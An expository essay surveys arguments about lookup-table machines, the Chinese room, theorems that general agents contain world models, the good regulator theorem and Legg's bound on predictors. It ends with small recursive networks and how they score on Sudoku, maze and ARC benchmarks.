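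The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned the question round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he calls memorised answers the best argument against a behavioural test. His calculation, in the supplement to Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, starts from the predictability of English. Each further letter carries about one bit of information, as much as the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At five letters a word and 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) different ways to fill t seconds. If the table needs at least one bit for each of them, a table of N bits can cover at most

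t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Shieber then makes N as large as he can. He takes a universe about 13.8 billion light-years across and stores one bit in every cube whose sides are one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is far more than anything could store. The table would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. In a universe ten times older, and so a thousand times larger in volume, it would cover 37.2 seconds.

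Even this is too generous, because a signal would need billions of years to fetch an entry from the far side. If a signal must cross the machine's radius before the conversation ends, a 36.6-second conversation limits that radius to 36.6 light-seconds. A sphere of that size can hold only enough entries for 27.2 seconds, which limits the radius further, and repeating the calculation soon converges on 27.1 seconds. If the signal must travel there and back, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds.

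| Table | Longest conversation it covers |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| The largest sphere that a signal can cross in time | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| The same sphere, at one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The formula also applies to language models. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, occupies 1.6 × 10¹³ bits if each parameter takes 16 bits. A table of that size would cover log₂(1.6 × 10¹³) / 16.7 ≈ 2.6 seconds of talk, and each further second would require a table about 100,000 times larger. A model of that size that converses sensibly for an hour, whatever the other person says, therefore can't be looking up whole conversations. It might still have memorised a great deal of text, and researchers have to look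 inside it to find out.

Shieber's bound supports the claim that behaviour is good evidence of what is inside an agent. If a machine that fits in a building passes a test lasting a few minutes, with a judge who is free to say anything, we can infer that it isn't Block's machine, but not much about what it is instead.

### Is it enough that the machine is possible?

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He reads the neo-Turing Test conception as a claim about what intelligence is, so one coherent counterexample refutes it, however large the machine would have to be. He adds that physics might permit the machine. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, creatures the size of electrons could write out the list and store it in the space of a human head.

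This answer works against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't undermine the view that a long and searching conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in the actual world, since good evidence need not rule out every imaginable exception. Shieber and Block can therefore both be right.

Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and the machine could do as badly as ordinary people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. The team could also combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those of Weizenbaum's program. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doesn't accept this. Suppose a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. As McDermott (2013) explains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Michio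 and every other name. Storing the name in a labelled slot would allow one branch for all of them, but whoever does this has started to write an ordinary program, and nobody has shown that a program with enough such savings would still be as trivial as the one Block described. McDermott allows the judge 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and about 50 turns, and estimates that the tree would have about 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰ positions, too many for a few tricks to make a serious difference.

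The size of the table also suggests a better definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a problem multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts this explosion. The lookup machine would not count as intelligent under this definition, because it relies on an enormous memory instead of averting the explosion.

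Block answers that anyone who accepts this amendment has accepted psychologism, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. The amendment is also ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since our own methods may work only because the problems we face are short enough. The amendment would not exclude every suspicious case either. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in the person's body. Its work doesn't explode as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. He thinks it is not intelligent, but admits that he has only sketched an argument for this. Intuitions about this example vary much more than intuitions about the list, since the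 computer does an immense amount of structured work.

### The Chinese room

John Searle published a thought experiment in 1980 with a broader conclusion. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass in Chinese messages, and the book tells him which characters to write in response. His replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. The book could contain any program, so if the argument works, no program is enough for understanding. Block's machine counts against only the crudest programs, and Block maintains that some systems that merely manipulate symbols are intelligent.

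The most common answer is the systems reply, according to which Searle is only the part of the system that carries out the program, and the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the book and throws it away. He argues that there is then no system apart from him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, points out that this depends on the book. A book could contain a complete Chinese course and tell Searle to translate each message into English, think of an answer and translate it back. Anyone who memorised that book would learn Chinese, though it would be no help to AI because it relies on the reader's English. Searle needs a book that produces the right replies without teaching Chinese to whoever memorises it. Levesque thinks no such book can exist. Since nobody knows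 what a book for Chinese would contain, he argues from a simpler case.

In Levesque's summation room, people pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a person who can't add has to pass back the sum. Levesque describes two books that would let them do this. Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, each with ten billion sections for the second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. Somebody who followed it would be looking up sums without adding, just as Searle would want. But Book A has 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque's generous estimate of the number of atoms in the universe is 10¹⁰⁰. A partial version would be useless. If it held 10²⁰ answers, about the most anyone could store when he was writing, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the sum of a randomly chosen list.

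Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures. To add 7 to 058, for example, the reader looks up 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, looks up 1 and 5 to get 06, and writes down the 6, which gives 065. Other procedures repeat this for the twenty digits in a column and then move one column to the left with the carry. Levesque says that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and the digits are unfamiliar symbols.

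Book B contains a table too, so using a table doesn't disqualify a method. Levesque also counts it as adding when someone uses a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, consulting it once for each number on the list. This method treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in a system with ten billion digits, and we do the same with ten digits when we use the sums we memorised as children. His criterion is whether the method extends. Book A is no use for a list of twenty-one numbers, while Book B would need perhaps one more page. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, he would not credit the device's user with knowing how to add, since one lookup is no evidence of a general procedure.

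Levesque concludes that any feasible way of doing the summation room's task must take the numbers apart, combine the pieces and put the results together, which is adding. Conversing in Chinese is far more complex than adding, so he thinks it absurd to suppose that someone could fake it.

This argument is convincing against lookup tables but less convincing against Searle. Any general method for getting sums right counts as adding, so the conclusion about the summation room nearly follows from the meaning of "adding". It is not obvious that any general method for producing good Chinese replies counts as understanding Chinese. Levesque grants that the reader of Book B need not connect the symbols with numbers or counting. The equivalent in the Chinese room would be a person who handles the character for "dog" correctly in every conversation without connecting it with dogs, which is how Searle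 describes himself. Levesque and Searle agree, in effect, about what this person can do, but disagree about whether to call it understanding.

### Could the table be intelligent after all?

Most people who hear about Block's machine agree that it isn't intelligent. McDermott thinks they agree too quickly, because they haven't considered where the table would come from. He begins by ruling out a table that people wrote. If an actor in another room answers the judge as Aunt Bertha would, that is obviously cheating. If a huge crowd of actors instead records a reply to each thing the judge might type next, and the machine plays back the one that fits, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The delay grows if the actors keep two or three turns ahead, and when they have recorded replies for every possible conversation, they have written Block's tree. McDermott sees no point at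 which this stops being cheating.

He then describes another way the table could arise. Suppose that psychologists write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, and that the program has beliefs and intentions if she does. Programmers routinely speed up code by doing some of its work in advance. Here they could do all of it in advance. For each thing the judge could type first, they run the program, store its reply and replace the calculation with the stored reply. They do the same for each possible second remark, and so on through the hour. The program might begin with a record that her husband's name is Herb. As the work goes on, "Herb" appears in an immense number of stored replies, until the program no longer needs the record. Eventually only a gigantic list of conditions and replies remains, which is Block's table.

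None of these steps changes what the program would type. McDermott asks at which step it stops being intelligent and finds no plausible answer, so he thinks we can't dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent. He also rejects a popular comparison between the machine and a person who can give square roots only by looking them up. The comparison treats the part of the computer that searches as though it were a person, but the candidate for intelligence is the whole computer, including the table.

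The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence. Removing grains from a heap one at a time never crosses a sharp line either, but a single grain is not a heap. The two halves of McDermott's argument are also in tension. To fill in the table, the programmers must run the Aunt Bertha program on every possible conversation, so if the program thinks, it does all its thinking before the judge arrives. If a table written by actors only relays the actors' thoughts after a delay, then a table written by a program seems only to relay the program's. McDermott needs a reason to treat the two tables differently. He stresses that the conversion is automatic and requires no sentient authors, but this doesn't show that the thinking survives in the finished table.

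His argument does show how strange the machine is. It is both simple and complex by the measures that separate a mileage counter from a chess player. It does almost no computation between input and output, and a few kilobytes could record its position in the tree, but the universe couldn't hold its full description. The table therefore doesn't show that something simple could hold a conversation, unless "simple" refers only to the computation done for each reply.

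In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If he is right, a behaviourist can deny that the machine is intelligent without looking inside it, and the example doesn't support psychologism.

Block considers two obvious ways the machine's behaviour might differ from a person's. The machine can't discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finished before it happened, but Block says the same would be true of an intelligent Robinson Crusoe. The machine also runs out of replies when the hour ends. Block answers that people run out too, since nobody could keep going for five hundred years, and that the programmers could prepare enough replies to last a human lifetime. A critic might insist that a person with unlimited memory, life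 and patience could go on for ever, whereas the list would still end. Block agrees. But to state this difference, the critic needs a theory about what is inside a person, one that distinguishes their language mechanisms from their memory and motivation.

Lookup tables have also recently appeared in an argument about consciousness, as distinct from intelligence. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, assumes that a scientific theory of consciousness makes predictions from a system's inner workings and that scientists check these against its behaviour. A lookup table has nothing inside except its inputs and outputs, so a prediction that it is conscious would rest on the same behaviour that scientists use as the check, and no observation could contradict it. Hoel then argues that a table could reproduce everything a language model outputs, with a very wide network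 of a single hidden layer as an intermediate step. If a theory implied that the model was conscious and the table wasn't, its predictions would differ for systems that provide identical evidence, and Hoel counts such a theory as refuted in advance. He thinks people may escape the argument because they learn continually, and a fixed table can't replace something that keeps changing. julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody could ever observe the table's behaviour. For Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes, the table would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. A commenter who appears to be Hoel replies that a counterexample we can define counts against a theory whether or not we can build it, and that other substitutes, such as the single-layer network, would work too. jacktlab, in *Did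 Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, objects that Hoel has to assume the falsity of two major positions: illusionism, on which consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, on which a non-physical mind acts on the body. The dispute over size resembles the one between Block and Shieber, but Block used the table as a counterexample to a definition, for which logical possibility is enough, while Hoel uses its behaviour as evidence in a scientific test.

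## A proof that general agents contain a world model

The block-catching networks evolved only the memory that their one task required. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, examines what an agent must contain if it can handle many tasks in the same environment. Its response to Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model is a theorem. If an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can set it goals and see which action it picks can work out approximately how its environment behaves. This holds however the agent learned and however it is built.

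### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent has at least two actions and always sees the current state. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can get from any state to any other. A list of these probabilities for every state, action and outcome would let anyone simulate the environment. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation to this list with a limit on its error.

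The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these sub-goals in order, and a goal can also let the agent choose between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms swapped. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, which is 3 here.

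An agent is a deterministic rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns one action. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves half the time. This standard applies only to results, with no assumptions about beliefs or reasoning.

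From the choices of an agent that meets the standard, we can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent is perfect (δ = 0). The limit on the error is then √(0.5 / (n − 1)), which is 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times the depth. An agent with half the best possible chance of success needs depth 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and one with a tenth of the best possible chance needs depth 501. Even a poor agent must therefore know its environment well if it can keep its failure rate steady over very long sequences.

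The limit on error is less useful for rare events. If P = 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 51 is almost 0.02, nearly twice P, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

### Reading a probability from a choice

If a robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and reliably picks the option more likely to succeed, its choice shows which option that is. The proof uses such choices to measure probabilities.

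Suppose a sticky door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times. Or it can turn right first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times. The robot returns to the closed door before each push. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its first turn is a bet on whether the door will open at most k times.

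With k = 2, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and more often with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent turns right. With k = 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it turns left. If we try every k from 0 to 10, its choice switches at 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. Any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would put the switch in the same place, and more pushes narrow that range. Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the outcome, and the first move takes one more. A goal with N pushes therefore has depth 2N + 1.

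An imperfect agent may not switch at exactly the right k. With δ = 0.5, it may take the worse bet as long as that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2 it may already turn left, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and at k = 3 it may still turn right. At k = 1 and k = 4 the probabilities are about 0.85 and 0.15, so it has to choose correctly. The first left turn must therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

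Good agents do better than the formula guarantees. For example, depth 51 allows 25 pushes, and if P is 0.5, a perfect agent switches at 12 or 13. This gives an error of 0.02 rather than the guaranteed 0.1.

These are strange goals for a robot. In the paper's formal language, "at most 12 times out of 25" is an "or" between 16,777,216 sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that much simpler bets are enough, in which the agent chooses between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. With the sticky door, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34, one success 0.30, and four failures 0.24. An agent that prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures, reveals that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

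### Agents that look one step ahead

The argument needs goals with more than one step. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it has to achieve on the next step but may fail at longer ones. They prove that its choices put no limits on any single probability. If a door has two handles, this agent has to pick the better one, but it can do so without knowing whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is perfect whatever the probabilities are.

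The proof is compatible with many of Brooks's robots having no world model. Allen's lowest layer only had to move the robot away from whatever was near it at that moment. The first theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single fixed goal, however many steps that goal takes, because it covers only agents that accept a whole family of bets. Herbert's search for soda cans was a long task, but Herbert could not be given a different one.

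### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. Their agents built a model of the environment from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps and used it to plan. They trained ten agents for each length of walk. The extraction method, a simplified version of the one in the proof, used only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error of the probabilities it recovered.

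| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked fairly well, because in practice an agent only needed to do well on average. Increasing the depth soon stopped helping, presumably because the method can only recover an agent's beliefs, and an agent with 500 steps of experience has many false beliefs.

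All these agents were built with a model, so the experiment could not show that an agent built without a model ends up with one. It is evidence that the extraction works under looser conditions than the proof requires.

### What the agent has to know in advance

Brooks could object that an agent can find things out when it needs them. A robot that isn't sure about the door could push it a few times before deciding. The goals in the proof don't allow this, because the first move commits the robot to a decision before it has touched the door. Kirsh argued that a creature can replace a model with well-timed looking only if its moves have no irreversible bad effects. The environment in the theorem has no irreversible moves, but the goals make the first move irreversible. An agent whose tasks always allowed a trial run could manage with much less knowledge.

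The theorem assumes a deterministic agent, but Cifuentes extended it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. The limit is needed because exactly one of the two bets comes true, so an agent that tosses a coin between them wins half the time without knowing anything. This is always at least half as good as the best agent. The guarantee is also weaker for random agents. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 51, it limits the error to about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

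Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the current state. Surprisingly, the theorem still holds, even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it, and it can achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. It only has to get the opening bet right, which requires knowing the probability. The result no longer holds in general if the goals are defined by what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same can be perfect at such goals and know nothing about the underlying states. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

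Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, deal with partial observation differently. They assume that we can reset the environment and repeat the test, and under that assumption they recover a model that predicts what the agent will observe.

The assumption that the probabilities never change is harder to drop. In offices like those where Brooks tested his robots, pushing a door may work on Monday and fail on Friday because someone has put a desk behind it. Unless the state includes the desk, there is no single P to recover. Richens and colleagues think more realistic environments would probably require even more of an agent, but they have not proved it.

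Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal up to depth n. They prove that an imperfect agent can't keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper. This may be because small losses compound: an agent with 99% of the best chance at each sub-goal has 37% of the best chance over 100 sub-goals and less than 1% over 500. The theorem therefore guarantees very accurate models at great depth only for agents that hardly exist. Lu and Wu's proof covers only agents whose actions depend on the current state and the goal alone. Such agents are at a disadvantage in any long sequence because they can't remember how far they have got.

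Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent on one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. Where the agent passes, they can guarantee a more precise estimate. For a horizon of 100 in their experiments, they limit the error to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% using the formula of Richens and colleagues. They also trained an agent in a 625-cell maze and placed a key and a door at transitions where it had passed the test. It found a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops.

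However, their test requires the true probability to decide whether the agent has passed, so it suits an engineer with a simulator better than someone who hopes to learn about an unknown environment from an agent. This may be unavoidable, because Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Without some independent check, we can't tell whether an agent is right about its actual environment or would be right only about a different one.

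### Containing a model and using one

The theorem shows that an agent's policy determines a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The conference version, by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), was titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer to what they proved, if it means that someone could extract the model from the policy.

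A lookup table like the one Block imagined, with an action for every history and goal, could meet the theorem's conditions as well as any planner. We could offer it the same bets and read off the same probabilities, although it never predicts anything. For the 20-state environment, we would need only the table's opening moves. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, and 26 bets on each would fix its probability to within 0.1. A list of 52,000 correct answers, each "left" or "right", would therefore contain a world model in the sense of the theorem. But it would be odd to call any entry a representation, since nothing in the table uses it to stand for a probability.

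A table that covered every goal would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so even its number of digits grows exponentially. A real agent that handled so many goals would need a far more compact method, but the theorem doesn't show what that method is. The theorem can also miss knowledge that an agent has, because an agent with an excellent model may plan so badly, and fail at so many goals, that its choices reveal little of what it knows.

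Brooks allowed partial models, so he could accept most of this. The theorem refutes the bolder view that an agent can be competent, without trial runs, at a wide range of long tasks and still lack the information needed to predict its environment. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use the term for anything from a learned simulator to a system that generates video, and that on some uses even a policy implicitly contains a world model.

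### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem has a similar reputation. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, devices that keep something steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does. They hoped to prove that a brain has to model its environment, and so to give neurology a theoretical foundation.

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes least varied, as measured by entropy. If a regulator sometimes gave different responses to the same event, and these led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. So in the best regulator, all the responses to a given event lead to the same outcome, and we can simplify it by keeping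 only one response for each event. This leaves a fixed rule from events to responses, and they call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system.

A greenhouse that heats itself in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and lowers its blinds in hot weather follows a rule that assigns an action to each state. So does a regulator that always does nothing in a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather. Richens and colleagues object that the rule may assign the same action to every state, and that a fixed rule is not meaningful evidence that an agent has a model. Their own theorem, by contrast, recovers numbers that we can check against the environment. In the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that a regulator that merely copied its input would also qualify as a model. Conant and Ashby themselves pointed out that other regulators might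 do just as well without being models, though these would be unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth then proved a stronger version. His regulator receives information in two rounds and has to store what it needs from the first round until the second. The second round also determines which of many problems it faces. Suppose the problems vary enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. If the regulator acts optimally and stores as little as possible, what it stores must be equivalent to the correct probabilities for the state of the system, given the first round. As in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent needs the information because it doesn't know in advance what it will have to do.

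Wentworth's result describes what the regulator stores internally, which the newer theorem leaves open. But the regulator stores only an estimate of the system's current state, not a model of how the system changes. The rule that turns this estimate into an action could still be a lookup table.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, defend the claim that every good regulator has a model by weakening what "has" means. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently describe its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with its sensory input. They mention Braitenberg's carts among the apparent counterexamples to the 1970 theorem, and explain such cases by saying that the model can be empty and the beliefs trivial. On their account the observer supplies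 the model, although the regularities that make the description possible are real. Because the theorem attributes a model to every successful regulator, it can't help us decide which agents have interesting ones.

### How short can a general predictor be?

None of these theorems sets a minimum length for the description of an agent. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, found one for predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must be roughly that complex itself.

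The reason is short. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its next guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore satisfy

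K(predictor) ≥ n − c

where c is the length of the extra lines. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits, a predictor has to be nearly a million bits long.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal predictor that seems to break this rule. It considers every program that could have printed the digits so far, gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and uses the weighted programs to predict the next digit. The definition is short, and the predictor learns every sequence that any program can print. But no computer can run it, because that would require knowing which of the programs still running will ever print another digit, and no general method can determine this. A predictor that we can run still needs a long description to learn as much.

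Legg's result limits one reading of Simon's thesis, in which a person is a simple learner who takes in complexity from the environment. A predictor's length doesn't include the digits it has read, so no amount of experience makes up for a program that is too short. But we built the sequence that defeats a predictor from the predictor itself. Beaches and offices aren't designed to contradict a learner, so a short learning program may do well in them.

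## A very small network that solves hard puzzles

Legg's limit applies to predictors that can learn everything up to some level of complexity. A program that only has to solve one kind of puzzle can be much shorter. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes an example, a neural network called the Tiny Recursive Model that has about 7 million parameters. The network solved most of a set of Sudokus and mazes on which language models tens of thousands of times larger scored zero. It also did fairly well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to measure general reasoning.

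### The loop

While it works on a puzzle, the network holds the question x, its current answer y, and a scratch state z. The answer y can be decoded into a filled-in grid at any moment, but z has no such reading. In one round, the network updates z six times and then updates y once:

z → net(x + y + z), six times
y → net(y + z), once

The same two layers of artificial neurons update both y and z. The network takes the question as input only when updating z, which distinguishes these updates from updates of y. Each improvement step consists of three rounds, and the network takes up to 16 steps, carrying y and z over from one step to the next.

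During training, a program compares y with the correct solution after every improvement step and adjusts the weights. The network therefore learns to improve whatever answer it has reached. An extra output estimates whether y is already right, and when the estimate is high enough, training moves on to another puzzle. This saves training time, but in tests the network takes all 16 steps.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried other designs on Sudoku, where the standard one solved 87.4% of the test puzzles. Replacing y and z with a single state lowered accuracy to 71.9%. Using four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, gave 79.5%. She suspects that bigger networks overfit when they have only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, but says she has no theory of why repetition helps so much more than size.

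### Scores then and now

The benchmarks came from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier model with 27 million parameters, based loosely on the brain. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for detail, and it also refines its answer repeatedly.

Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles. A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per test puzzle. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze, and that path is always more than 110 squares long. An ARC puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. Each puzzle allows two attempts at applying the rule to a new grid.

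| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network, one pass | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0% | 0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini-high | Undisclosed | 0% | 0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
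| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | Not reported | Not reported | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The scores in the top row come from several networks, because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate one for each kind of puzzle. The Sudoku figure comes from a 5-million-parameter version without attention, which most current networks use to relate distant parts of their input. The same design scored zero on mazes, and a version with attention scored 74.7% on Sudoku. The language models were general-purpose systems that had to work from a description of the puzzle, while the small networks for Sudoku and ARC had trained on up to 1,000 altered copies of every puzzle in their training sets.

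Language models have since overtaken the small networks on ARC by a wide margin. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competition, lists GPT-6.2 on its *Results* scoreboard in November 2026 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Gemini 4 model within about two points of it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition, which restricts entrants to modest hardware, was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. The entry uses a language model with 176 billion parameters to write and test programs that carry out each puzzle's rule.

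Small recursive networks have improved too. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) report scores of 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme and 87.4% on Maze-Hard with 7 million parameters, but only 49.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 13.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The language models that scored zero on Sudoku and mazes date from early 2025, so their results are no guide to how current models would do.

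### Taking the predecessor apart

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted millions of views online, mostly for its brain-like design. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles and then changed one part at a time. The model scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is respectable for its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

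The hierarchy mattered little. When the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score came within about five points of the original. The refinement loop mattered a great deal. Allowing one refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with 16 passes but tested with only one scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

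The altered copies of puzzles, made by rotating and flipping grids or swapping colours, were also essential, although 300 per puzzle did almost as well as 1,000. Wang and colleagues had trained the model on 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which they would later test it. This wasn't cheating in the usual sense, since the model saw only the worked examples of those 400 and never the answers it had to produce. When ARC Prize dropped the other 560 puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from practising on the examples of the test puzzles.

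The model has to train on a puzzle's examples beforehand because it doesn't see them when it answers. It receives only one input grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. Training has to attach the right rule to each code, so the model can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. In ARC Prize's interpretation, training writes a small program for each puzzle into the weights.

### What the small networks depend on

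The Tiny Recursive Model kept its predecessor's learned code for each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a released version that scored 40%. When they gave it the wrong code for each puzzle but left the grids unchanged, it scored zero. They also found that voting over 1,000 altered copies of each test puzzle accounted for 10.75 of the 40 points, and that the first round of recursion already gave 38.25%, so later rounds added little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained an ordinary small transformer from scratch on the examples, also with a learned code for each puzzle, and it did about as well as the recursive models on ARC-AGI-1.

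Repetition matters much more for Sudoku. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with four other networks of roughly the same size. The three networks that repeatedly revised their answer got steadily closer to the solution over 16 steps, while the other two kept getting more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. A recurrent network without the hierarchy did slightly better than the original, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding.

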